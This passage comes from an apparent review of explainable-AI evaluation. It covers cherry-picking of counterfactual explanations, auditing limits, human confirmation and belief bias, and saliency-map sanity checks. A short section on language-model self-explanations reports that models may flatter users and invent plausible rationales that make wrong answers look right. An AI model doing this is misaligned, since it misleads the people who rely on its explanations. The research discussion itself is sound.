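Mothilal and colleagues extended this loss to produce several counterfactuals at once. Their program, DiCE, adds a reward for counterfactuals that differ from one another, so that a person is more likely to find one they can act on. This method uses the model's gradients, so it is model-specific, but DiCE also includes model-agnostic methods.

DiCE's random search makes 1,000 copies of the input and changes one randomly chosen feature in each to a random value. It then changes another randomly chosen feature in each copy, and continues until enough copies get the desired output. The published code always completes at least two rounds, then draws at random from all the copies that got the desired output. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes the search, roughly correctly,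 as returning the first valid counterfactual it finds.

The difference matters for the refused applicant. If the program draws every new value independently, two rounds produce five different successes:

1. The applicant gains a steady income.
2. The applicant gains a spouse.
3. The applicant gains both.
4. The applicant gains a steady income and loses the long residence.
5. The applicant gains a spouse and loses the long residence.

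When asked for one counterfactual, the program picks one of these five with equal probability. Three of them include an unnecessary change, and two don't mention marriage, so the random seed determines whether the applicant learns about marriage.

An unnecessary change can also make a model appear to use a feature it ignores. If the bank's formula were 0.7 × a + 0.2 × c, which ignores marriage, the program could still return the third answer. An analyst should change marital status or race back and check whether the decision reverts before treating the change as evidence that the model uses that feature.

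### Why several valid answers remain

Researchers mostly judge counterfactuals by three measures. Proximity is the distance between the original and the changed input. Sparsity is the number of features that change, so fewer is better. Mothilal and colleagues instead use the share of features left unchanged, for which higher is better. Plausibility is how closely the changed input resembles real cases.

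There may be no counterfactual that is best on all three. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, a tutorial for the software, explains why a random forest predicts a low income for a 27-year-old single man who left education after school. One counterfactual from the random search makes him 85 with an associate degree. It changes only two features, but it isn't plausible advice. The tutorial also tries a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good candidates, and a search for similar people in the data. In the initial run of each, all four counterfactuals made the man married, but none of the six counterfactuals from the first two runs of the random search did. Someone checking whether the model relies on marital status could therefore get opposite impressions from the same software, depending on the search method.

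Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured disagreement among explanations by applying ten counterfactual algorithms, along with Anchors and SHAP, to 200 cases from each of 40 datasets. With two models per dataset, this produced 192,000 explanations. For one woman whose predicted income was under $50,000, one algorithm changed only her capital gains. Another changed ten of her 14 features, including her sex, and a third found no counterfactual.

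For 99.6% of features on average, at least one of the ten algorithms gave an explanation that left the feature unchanged, so someone free to choose among them could avoid it. An explanation that included a particular feature was available less often, for about 62% of features with a random forest and 63% with a neural network.

The 99.6% figure is high mainly because short counterfactuals leave out most features. The algorithm with the shortest explanations changed about 15% of the features, so it alone would let someone avoid about 85%. The other nine algorithms make it possible to avoid nearly all of the rest. But the figure may understate the choice available, because Brughmans and colleagues used only one explanation per algorithm for each case, and Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that a single method can give several explanations of the same decision.

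Brughmans and colleagues point out that counterfactuals can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong, because each one changes the prediction. But a true counterfactual sounds like the reason for a decision, so the person who receives it has little cause to ask for another.

### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to an explanation specification, which ranks the candidate explanations for each person from best to worst. The specification can cover several models, methods and seeds, and must include a way to break ties. A provider cherry-picks by reporting any candidate other than the top-ranked one, even if it does so unintentionally and the reported explanation is true.

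They illustrate it with a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model refuses her a loan, and the search finds five counterfactuals:

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
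| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Choosing by sparsity favors candidate 1, which shows that gender matters, while choosing by proximity favors candidate 3, which does not change gender. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. A change of gender or job counts as 1, and income and age are scaled from 0 (the lowest value among the applicant and the candidates) to 1 (the highest).

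Suppose the bank's rule was sparsity but it reported candidate 3. That is cherry-picking, but the bank could tell an auditor that its rule was proximity, which is a legitimate rule, and the report would look correct. Hinns and colleagues call it "omittance" when the stated specification leaves out part of the real one. The same problem affects surrogate models, because several can imitate a model about equally well and a provider can show the one that makes the model look fairest.

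The closest candidate also depends on how proximity is calculated. If we add up the scaled changes without squaring them, candidates 1 and 3 tie at 1.3. If the search had not found candidates 2 and 5, the highest age would be 32 instead of 35, the distance of candidate 3 would rise to 1.12, and candidate 1 would be closest. A specification therefore has to state the measure's scale and formula as well as its name.

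An explanation can also follow the rule and still omit what the applicant most needs to know. Explanations can tie, as in the search for anchors, and a bank that breaks ties by column order could report "steady income" every time without this counting as cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues accept that any tie-break is arbitrary, and say that frequent ties cast doubt on the specification.

### What an auditor can detect

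Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated models, methods, code, seeds and ranking rule | Whether the reported explanation ranks first under the stated procedure |
| Partial | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the stated procedure could plausibly have produced it |
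| Explanations only | The reported explanations | Whether they contradict a claim about the model |

Even with full access, an auditor can check only the procedure the provider states. Rerunning it doesn't establish that the provider never tried another one.

The experiments use Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the full-access tests, the provider runs DiCE's random search with ten seeds to explain one random forest, which gives up to ten different candidates per person. The provider secretly avoids any candidate that changes sex, relationship or marital status.

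When the stated rule was proximity, ten cases were enough to expose selective reporting, because some reported explanations were farther from the original input than the best candidate. Ten cases were not enough when the stated rule was sparsity, because each reported explanation changed as few features as the best candidate. When Hinns and colleagues extended the audit to 100 cases, eight reported explanations changed more features than necessary.

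Sparsity is a whole number, usually small, so many candidates tie, and a provider can often avoid a feature without reporting a worse score. A small audit can also miss the cases where the provider made a worse choice. If 8% of all cases would reveal one, ten random cases have about a 43% chance of revealing none. An auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An auditor with partial access may not know the seeds and has to judge whether the reported explanations look unusual. Hinns and colleagues tested this with 50 seeds for training the model and 50 for the counterfactual search. They ran each seed twice, once allowing changes to every feature and once only to non-sensitive ones, and averaged the number of changes (sparsity) over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs with matching seeds, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average, even though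 it had fewer options.

The random search stops once it has enough successes, without looking for the best one. With fewer features to try, it may make fewer changes to features that don't help. This doesn't mean that the restriction improves explanations in general. Hinns and colleagues add that with a fixed computing budget, a smaller search can return higher-scoring explanations while excluding the ones an auditor wants to see.

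An auditor can therefore learn little from a high or low score. Changing the seed for the counterfactual search moved the averages more than changing the seed for the model did, and switching between DiCE's methods moved them more than changing seeds within the random search. Explanations that avoided the sensitive features often fell near the middle of this ordinary variation, so an auditor who flagged them as suspicious would also have to flag many honest runs.

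These comparisons all use quality scores, which limits both the study and the auditor. An auditor with full access could instead count which features the explanations mention. Suppose that in each of 20 cases, half of the candidates tied for first change marital status, and the provider claims to break ties at random. If that claim is true, the chance that none of the 20 reported explanations changes marital status is about one in a million. This test would fail if the provider's stated rule was to break ties by column order, because following that rule could produce the same pattern.

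An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. If the auditor can't rule out any model or explanation method, any explanation could have come from some combination of the two, and the auditor can't know which other explanations were available. Finding one better candidate is enough to expose cherry-picking, but showing that none occurred may require checking every possible candidate.

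Hinns and colleagues describe one exception, which applies when the provider claims to use a simple type of model. Suppose one refused applicant learns that a higher income would have led to approval, and another that a lower income would have. A linear model can't produce both explanations, because more income always pushes its score in the same direction. If the provider said the model was linear, the applicants could show that something was wrong by comparing their explanations. They still wouldn't know whether the provider had cherry-picked the explanations or misdescribed the model.

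### Deliberate selection and honest bias

Cherry-picking in this sense includes mistakes made in good faith. Suppose a loan officer runs the random search for the refused applicant and gets "You would have been approved if you were married." The officer is sure that marriage can't affect a loan, assumes the result is a glitch, and runs the search again with another seed. The second search returns "You would have been approved with a steady income," and the officer sends that. Another officer, who knows that the model uses marriage and wants to hide this, takes the same steps.

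If the bank's rule is to report the first of any tied explanations, both officers have cherry-picked. But if each file records only the second seed, an auditor who reruns the explanation with that seed will get "steady income" and find nothing wrong. One officer acted from confirmation bias and the other meant to deceive, but their files are identical, so the auditor would need other evidence to tell which was which, such as a message in which an officer explains the decision. For the same reason, an auditor who does find a lower-ranked explanation can conclude that the officer broke the rule, but not that the officer was dishonest.

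There can also be good reasons to leave a feature out. A bank shouldn't advise anyone to get married for a loan, and Mothilal and colleagues expect users or experts to tell the program which features people can't change. Such a restriction is reasonable if the applicant wants advice, but an undisclosed restriction is misleading if the applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair.

### Alternatives to detection after the fact

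Because quality scores aren't a reliable way to detect selective reporting, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the explanations providers can choose from. They want providers to disclose all settings and seeds, along with the computing budget. The budget should preferably be given as a number of model evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware. Where randomness is unavoidable, a policy should set the seeds beforehand or require results that combine several seeds. They also ask software developers to give users full control of the seeds, and regulators to agree on standard specifications for fields such as banking.

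Auditors should still rerun the stated procedure and check how much the explanations change with different random seeds. Hinns and colleagues stress that a successful rerun shows only that the procedure could have produced the explanation. The provider may have tried other procedures and left them out of the record.

Brughmans and colleagues discuss giving the affected person every counterfactual, so that the provider could not choose which to report. This would be simple for the refused applicant, because the two counterfactuals with one change each fit in a sentence and reveal the role of marriage. For larger models, Brughmans and colleagues worry that a full list would overwhelm people and disclose too much of a company's model. Leofante and Potyka (2024), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, find that reporting several counterfactuals can provide theoretical guarantees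 of robustness. The number required can be prohibitively large, so they select a smaller, diverse set.

Combining several counterfactuals into one summary is another option, but Brughmans and colleagues suspect that the methods for combining them would then disagree with one another. They think it is most practical, for now, for providers to document how they arrived at an explanation, including their choice of data and model, and submit that record to a third party for review.

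A regulator may not need the provider's explanations to find out whether a model discriminates. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. If allowed to query the bank's model, the regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in marital status, and the decision would change in every pair where the applicant has no steady income.

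## How human choice undermines the evaluation of explanations

A preference for expected explanations can distort research on explanation methods as well as decisions about loans. Researchers often test a method by asking people what they think of its explanations. These people can't see why the model made its prediction, so they compare the explanation with the reason they would have expected. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports that many studies still assume people will recognise a good explanation. It adds that developers who judge their own systems are especially prone to confirmation bias.

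### Four cases that look like two

Suppose two banks approve the same applicant, who has a steady income (a), a spouse (b) and long residence (c). The first bank uses a sound model, which computes the score as 0.7 × a + 0.2 × c and does not use marriage. The second bank's model is flawed because it computes the score as 0.7 × b + 0.2 × c and does not use income. An explanation method gives the feature that mattered most, but it sometimes gives income in place of marriage, or the reverse.

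| Model | Explanation | What the judge sees | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | Steady income | Nowhere |
| Sound | Unfaithful | Marriage | In the explanation |
| Flawed | Faithful | Marriage | In the model |
| Flawed | Unfaithful | Steady income | In both |

A judge who sees "steady income" will probably accept both the model and the explanation. Accepting both is right in the first row, but wrong on both counts in the last. A judge who sees "marriage" knows something is wrong but can't tell what. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the same four cases with heat maps, and mark only the first as one where judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion.

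When Kaur and colleagues showed people rearranged charts, the explanation was unfaithful, but people blamed the model. Someone rating explanations is more likely to make the opposite mistake and give a faithful explanation a low rating because it revealed a real flaw in the model. If people rate explanations by how they look, faithful ones will therefore tend to get high ratings only when the model is sound.

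Judging explanations by whether they match expectations can reverse a comparison of methods. Suppose a researcher tests two methods on ten models, eight of which are sound. A perfectly faithful method produces the expected explanation for the eight sound models and strange ones for the other two, so it scores eight out of ten. A program that always prints the expected explanation, "steady income", without querying the model scores ten.

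The table simplifies real cases. An unfaithful explanation of a sound model may look normal by chance, and a true explanation may be incomplete, as "steady income" is for the original lending formula.

### How picking hides a flaw

The problem gets worse when the judge can choose among several explanations. Suppose a model has a flaw, and a judge has six explanations of one prediction, each from a different method. Each explanation has a 70% chance of revealing the flaw, independently of the others (these numbers are invented for illustration). A judge who picks one at random sees the flaw 70% of the time. A judge who accepts any explanation that looks normal sees it only when all six reveal it, which happens about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). With two explanations the figure would be 49%, so each extra method makes this judge more likely to miss the flaw.

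Real methods are not independent. For instance, Krishna and colleagues found that four gradient-based methods formed two pairs, with close agreement within each pair. The table compares three kinds of judge under different assumptions about how the six methods are related.

| Relation between the six methods | Accepts any normal-looking explanation | Takes one at random | Investigates any warning |
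|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Three pairs, identical within each pair | 34% | 70% | 97% |
| All identical | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the correlation between any two methods is r, one simple model is that all six give the same result with probability r and are independent otherwise. The picking judge then sees the flaw with probability 0.7r + 0.12(1 − r), which is about 41% when r is 0.5. Positive correlation reduces the effect of the judge's preference, but only because it leaves less to choose from. Negative correlation makes the judge miss more flaws. Four methods that each miss 30% of flaws could together provide a normal-looking explanation for every flaw if they missed different ones.

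Investigating every warning has a drawback too. If each explanation gives a false warning for 10% of sound models, 47% of sound models will receive at least one false warning from six independent explanations. The picking judge almost never raises a false alarm, since all six explanations would have to be wrong at once, but the judge's approval is weak evidence that the model is sound. If the model initially has a 50% chance of being flawed, a normal-looking explanation reduces that chance to 25% when it is chosen at random, but only to 47% when it is found by picking.

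Picking also favours the worse method when a judge must choose between two explanations. Suppose one method reveals a flaw 90% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, again independently. When only one of the two explanations reveals the flaw, the normal-looking one comes from the worse method nine times out of ten, so a judge who prefers normal-looking explanations will choose the worse method in nine out of ten such cases.

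### Belief bias in forward simulation

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output, and the researcher can check whether they were right. But if the model usually gives the correct answer, participants can predict well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the explanation.

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested how much belief bias affects the evaluation of explanations. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by prior belief instead of by its logic. For example, people are more likely to reject a valid argument that no birds can fly than one of the same form that no cats can fly.

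In the reading-comprehension task, participants saw a question and a passage from Wikipedia, and had to select the words that a BERT model would give as its answer. One model answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The researchers trained another to find the last word of the question and answer with that word's first occurrence in the passage. This model was right about 15% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw the ten words that received the most credit from either the plain gradient or integrated gradients. After predicting each answer, participants saw the model's real answer, so they could learn how it behaved.

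| Model and explanation | Participant gave the model's answer | Participant gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good model, no explanation | 45% | 46% |
| Good model, integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Good model, plain gradient | 79% | 81% |
| Strange model, no explanation | 16% | 48% |
| Strange model, integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Strange model, plain gradient | 69% | 6% |

Without explanations, people predicted the correct answer for the strange model far more often than the answer it actually gave, even after 15 practice examples. Both kinds of explanation made these predictions much more accurate. Integrated gradients helped more for the good model, while the plain gradient helped more for the strange one, where the 11-point difference was statistically significant. A researcher who tested only the good model, as is usual, would have recommended integrated gradients,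 which did worse when people's prior beliefs didn't help them.

The experiment divided 123 participants among 12 combinations of model, text and explanation, with about ten people in each, so a few unusually careful participants could have affected the comparison. The strange model is also artificial, and the plain gradient may work well for a rule that copies one word but not for the flaws of ordinary models. The study supports neither method as strongly as it supports the conclusion that the choice of test model can determine which method wins.

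González and colleagues also asked 48 people to judge from explanations which of two models would perform better in real-world use. When choosing between the good model and the strange one, people were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with the plain gradient. The researchers then replaced the strange model with an ordinary but weaker one, about 20 points behind the good model on a standard accuracy score. People using the plain gradient were still right 85% of the time, but those using integrated gradients were right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

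In half of their comments on this second comparison, people using integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. That could mean the explanations were poor, or that the models relied on words that people found irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients was the more faithful method, and participants had no way to find out.

### Helpful ratings and correct judgements

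People may even prefer an explanation unconnected to the model. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) first asked 40 people to answer questions about short texts and explain their answers in writing or by highlighting words. Each of 136 new participants then judged whether eight answers to such questions were correct. Four of the eight were wrong. Some participants saw the human highlighting, and others saw highlighting from integrated gradients or from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The researchers told everyone in this second group that all the answers and explanations came from an AI.

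Participants rated the human highlighting 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, but those who saw it did not judge answers more accurately. People judged 72% of the answers correctly with human highlighting, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no highlighting. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and each group had only about 15 people, so we can't conclude that the human highlighting did harm.

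The human highlighting couldn't be faithful to the model, because the people who made it were explaining their own answers. Its high ratings are not irrational, though, because raters were asked how much an explanation helped in checking an answer, and highlighting the right passage seems helpful for that. A control condition that highlighted only the answer got similar ratings. Treating these ratings as evidence of faithfulness would be a mistake.

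Participants who trusted the AI more judged fewer of its answers correctly (correlation −0.38), as did those who were more satisfied with its explanations (−0.25). This is partly due to the study's design, in which half of the answers were wrong, giving an advantage to participants inclined to reject answers. That advantage would shrink with a more accurate AI. Participants correctly judged 95% of the correct answers but only 52% of the wrong ones.

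Pafla and colleagues propose that people compare an explanation with the words they would have highlighted themselves, and call this explanation confirmation bias. They admit to having done it while preparing the study, when they were pleased with machine highlighting that resembled their own choices and disappointed by the rest. They did not test the idea directly, but it fits their finding that participants rated human highlighting above integrated gradients for quality only when the answer was correct, presumably because participants agreed about which words should matter.

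Doctors' reports about their own use of explanations may also be unreliable. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study of clinical decisions by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much influence the explanations had. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct output from incorrect.

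### Empty explanations and irrelevant detail

An explanation can also be true but useless, which researchers call placebic, after placebo pills. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested such explanations with chess puzzles. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended moves, then solved up to five without help. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," which they already knew because the assistant only recommended the best moves. A third group got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

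According to the abstract, most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality, but the survey of 96 participants didn't show this. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups, and neither did ratings of the explanations' power to explain. Performance did differ, with an average test score of 0.129 after useful explanations and 0.102 after empty ones. The score for a puzzle was one divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds, so for someone who solves a puzzle in two moves, these averages correspond to 30 and 48 seconds.

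A survey alone would therefore have missed the difference between a useful explanation and an empty one. But with about 30 people per group, the survey could also have missed a real difference in satisfaction, so it doesn't show that people found the explanations equally good. The useful explanations did not produce significantly better scores than no explanations. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the study concerns how people rate explanations, not how any particular method performs.

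*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) provides evidence that adding material increases trust. The study's model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, and its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. It was 93.7% accurate, whereas predicting that everyone passes would have been 94.8% accurate.

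The 83 participants reviewed eight candidates in one of three conditions. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and profiles of three similar candidates. The information was all accurate, but none of it revealed the rule.

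The third group agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were also more satisfied with the explanation than either other group, and trusted the model more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

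The effect on fairness ratings was weaker. Only answers to the question about race differed significantly, averaging 3.9 out of 7 in the first group and 4.8 in each of the others. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of its content, because Correll and colleagues showed the real exam results for the three similar candidates instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide the rule. An honest explanation of the same length might have had the opposite effect.

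### Agreement with human-annotated reasons

Instead of asking people to rate explanations, researchers can have annotators mark in advance the words or regions that justify the correct answer, then use a program to measure how much each explanation overlaps with them. This is cheaper and more repeatable than running a new survey for every method, but the annotators know no more about the model than survey participants do. If they mark "steady income" as the reason for every approval when the bank's model uses only marital status, a faithful explanation scores zero, while an unfaithful one that cites steady income gets full marks.

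In the study by Pafla and colleagues, the two machine methods overlapped with human highlighting by only 22% to 24% when human and model were both right or both wrong. We can't tell from this whether the methods failed or the model relied on different words from people, because the overlap depends on both the model and the explanation. Low overlap is evidence that the model relies on the wrong words if we know the explanations are faithful, but it counts against the explanation method if we know the model relies on the words people marked.

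The researchers then limited the machine highlighting to the top 15 words per text, about as many as people had marked, hoping to make it look more human. This is reasonable for a display, but it shows how a human standard can influence a method before anyone has tested it.

People also differ in the reasons they mark. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds and values may disagree about both the label and the justification. Comparing explanations with a single annotator's choice treats one defensible view as the truth. The position paper recommends allowing several valid human explanations and collecting judgements from people with relevant expertise, since medical terms that a doctor would recognise as nonsense may impress a layperson. This should give a better measure of plausibility, but it would not measure faithfulness,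 because even experts who agree may describe reasons that the model didn't use.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

Large language models can write explanations of their own answers, called self-explanations. A self-explanation written after the answer is a kind of post-hoc explanation. Reasoning written before the answer is different, because it becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the answer.

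These explanations are especially likely to pass a plausibility test. According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, developers train language models to be coherent and helpful, and the models tend to agree with their users, which makes their explanations more likely to fit what a user already believes. The paper calls such explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". It cites Ajwani and colleagues, who use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right.

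One condition in the study by Pafla and colleagues resembles this. ChatGPT was instructed to explain why another model's answers were correct, even when they weren't. Participants judged 67.5% of the answers correctly with these explanations and 72.5% without any. The difference wasn't significant, but the explanations didn't provide the help their fluency might suggest.

The position paper gives three reasons to doubt the faithfulness of self-explanations:

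1. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to the process that produced its answer.
2. Asking for an explanation can change the answer.
3. The model may invent a coherent rationale, for example to agree with the user.

The first reason is not conclusive, because a model could learn to predict its own behaviour without observing the process behind it. The accuracy of its explanations therefore has to be tested. But the usual tests are hard to interpret, because a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, and small changes such as a missing comma can alter its output. A test that removes words may therefore measure the model's sensitivity to small changes as well as the importance of the words.

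Models can also make the same prediction without the evidence their explanations cite. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a model may continue to predict a review's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses sentiment. The paper takes this as a reason to distrust tests that remove words, but accepts that the explanation may have been unfaithful instead. The explanation does seem unfaithful if it credits only the removed words. But if it credits just one of several words that would each have been enough, the model can still make the same prediction without that word even though it used it, just as a married applicant is still approved after losing their income.

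Variation between runs also makes it easy for users to pick the explanation they prefer. A user who dislikes one explanation can ask for another, and can get six different accounts of the same answer from a single model.

The position paper proposes treating self-explanations as arguments for people to examine, and evaluating whether they help people make better decisions. In medicine, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who can check the arguments against the patient's records without knowing how the model produced them. But the paper also insists that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with this proposal. Whether an explanation must be faithful probably depends on its use. A good argument for a diagnosis can be useful even if it isn't the model's real reason, but an auditor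 checking whether a model uses race needs the real reason.

### The charge of confirmation bias and the reply

Critics of post-hoc explanation in medicine argue against relying on it because people tend to fill gaps in the explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe how explanations can fail and misinform decisions about individual patients. They caution against requiring models used in clinics to be explainable.

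Part of the criticism concerns the "interpretability gap". According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, LIME or SHAP can mark a feature as important without telling a clinician why. Clinicians supply the reason from their own knowledge, and may wrongly assume that the model relies on the same things they would. For example, if a heat map highlights part of a lung in an X-ray, a doctor may think that the model has detected signs of pneumonia there, when it has actually responded to the sharpness of the image in that area.

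This problem is more serious than the one in the table of four cases, where a faithful explanation of a flawed model at least looked strange. Here the heat map is faithful about the location, and nothing looks wrong even though the model is flawed. This can happen with a single explanation, without anyone choosing among several. Han and colleagues found that doctors gave higher ratings to models with the expected highlighting even when the explanation barely matched the model, which supports the claim that experts read their own knowledge into explanations.

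*Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, which cites Ghassemi and colleagues, takes the criticism further and concludes that current methods can't give the reasons behind a prediction for an individual patient. This is too sweeping if it means that the methods reveal nothing about that prediction. A counterfactual shows how the model responds to one patient's data, though the clinician may misunderstand it.

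*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that human experts are biased too, and that if bias were enough to disqualify explanations, we would also have to give up expert explanations and rely only on fixed if-then rules. This is a good answer to the claim that confirmation bias alone makes an explanation worthless. It is a weaker answer to the worry about clinics, because a biased doctor who reads an unreliable explanation has two sources of error instead of one, and may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

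The paper's case study offers better support. Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreatic tissue and used post-hoc methods to see what the models relied on. The best model relied mainly on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, not on the beta cells that traditional accounts of the disease emphasise. The explanations also highlighted how close the islets, which contain these cells, were to fat cells. The researchers kept these unexpected results, turned them into measurements such as the distance from islets to fat cells, and tested them statistically, controlling for age, sex and body mass index. The distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes.

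The case shows that careful researchers can learn something unexpected from an explanation, but the finding depended on a test that did not involve the explanation. Klein and colleagues wanted to learn about a disease, so they could measure the tissue, and their finding would stand even if the explanation had misrepresented the model. A doctor treating one patient usually has no time for such a study and needs to know whether the prediction for that patient is reliable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* is explicitly about scientific discovery with supervised models. It acknowledges that it relies mainly on one case and doesn't turn its central idea, that explanations are true within stated bounds, into measurable criteria. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, and the criticism of explanations for individual patients remains largely unanswered.

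Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorously validating the model itself, on both internal and external data, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. One advantage is that a patient's outcome doesn't depend on what the evaluator expected. But high accuracy can hide a flaw if the test data contain the same coincidence as the training data, such as a steady income for every married applicant. External data help only if they include people for whom a sound model and a flawed one would make different predictions.

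## Tests and procedures that limit the effect of human bias

Researchers can keep a judge's expectations from affecting a test by setting it up so that the correct result is known before anyone sees an explanation. They can erase what a model has learned and check that its explanations change, or test explanations on a model built so that they know how it makes its predictions. They can also delete the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how much accuracy falls. None of these tests can prove that an explanation is faithful, and all of them still require researchers to make choices.

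### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by computing a map before and after randomising the weights. In the cascading version, they randomise one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compare maps after each step. In a related test, they shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so if its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

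When the weights were random, maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed at any stage. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any model. People can't test a map just by looking at it, because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird".

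The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched those from the trained network. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is black. The trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.6, and the random network's are −0.7, 0.3, −0.9 and 0.5. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) for the trained network and (0, 0, −0.9, 0.5) for the random one. A display that ignores signs ranks the pixels in the same order both times, partly because the black pixels get zero whatever the weights are.

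Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that prints "steady income" for every model would fail, but a program that names a feature at random would probably pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random maps do very well on SSIM, a standard measure of similarity between images. One of its factors is

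(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero, so the factor is nearly zero and the maps count as very different. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why gradient maps passed.

A faithful method can also fail the randomisation test, because randomising the layers near the output leaves the lower layers intact. If the first layer of the bank's network gives the applicant's phone number zero weight, the number cannot affect the output, whatever the later layers do. A faithful explanation would therefore give it zero importance both before and after randomisation, and the test would count this similarity against the method. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation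 (LRP) did poorly under randomisation. Yet these methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred regions of the image and measured the model's response. The researchers agree that explanations should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

The choice of task matters too. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network's map may highlight the digit, as a correct map for the trained network would. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave different maps for the two networks and highlighted the correct photograph for the trained one.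 Their evidence consists of example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against relying on, though Yona and Greenfeld at least knew which region was correct.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on how researchers measure similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, after randomising a network's last three layers. The similarity of the maps was about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, but about 0.45 to 0.56 on SSIM. A researcher who reported only one measure could make the method look either insensitive or responsive to the randomisation.

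The test can also be applied to model-agnostic methods, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) did with LIME and KernelSHAP. With every layer randomized, the network's output no longer depended on which image regions were present, so both methods gave constant maps, which correctly explain such a network. The paper counts a constant map as having zero similarity to any other map, so the methods' score in this case comes from that convention.

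### Controls for explanations of a network's internals

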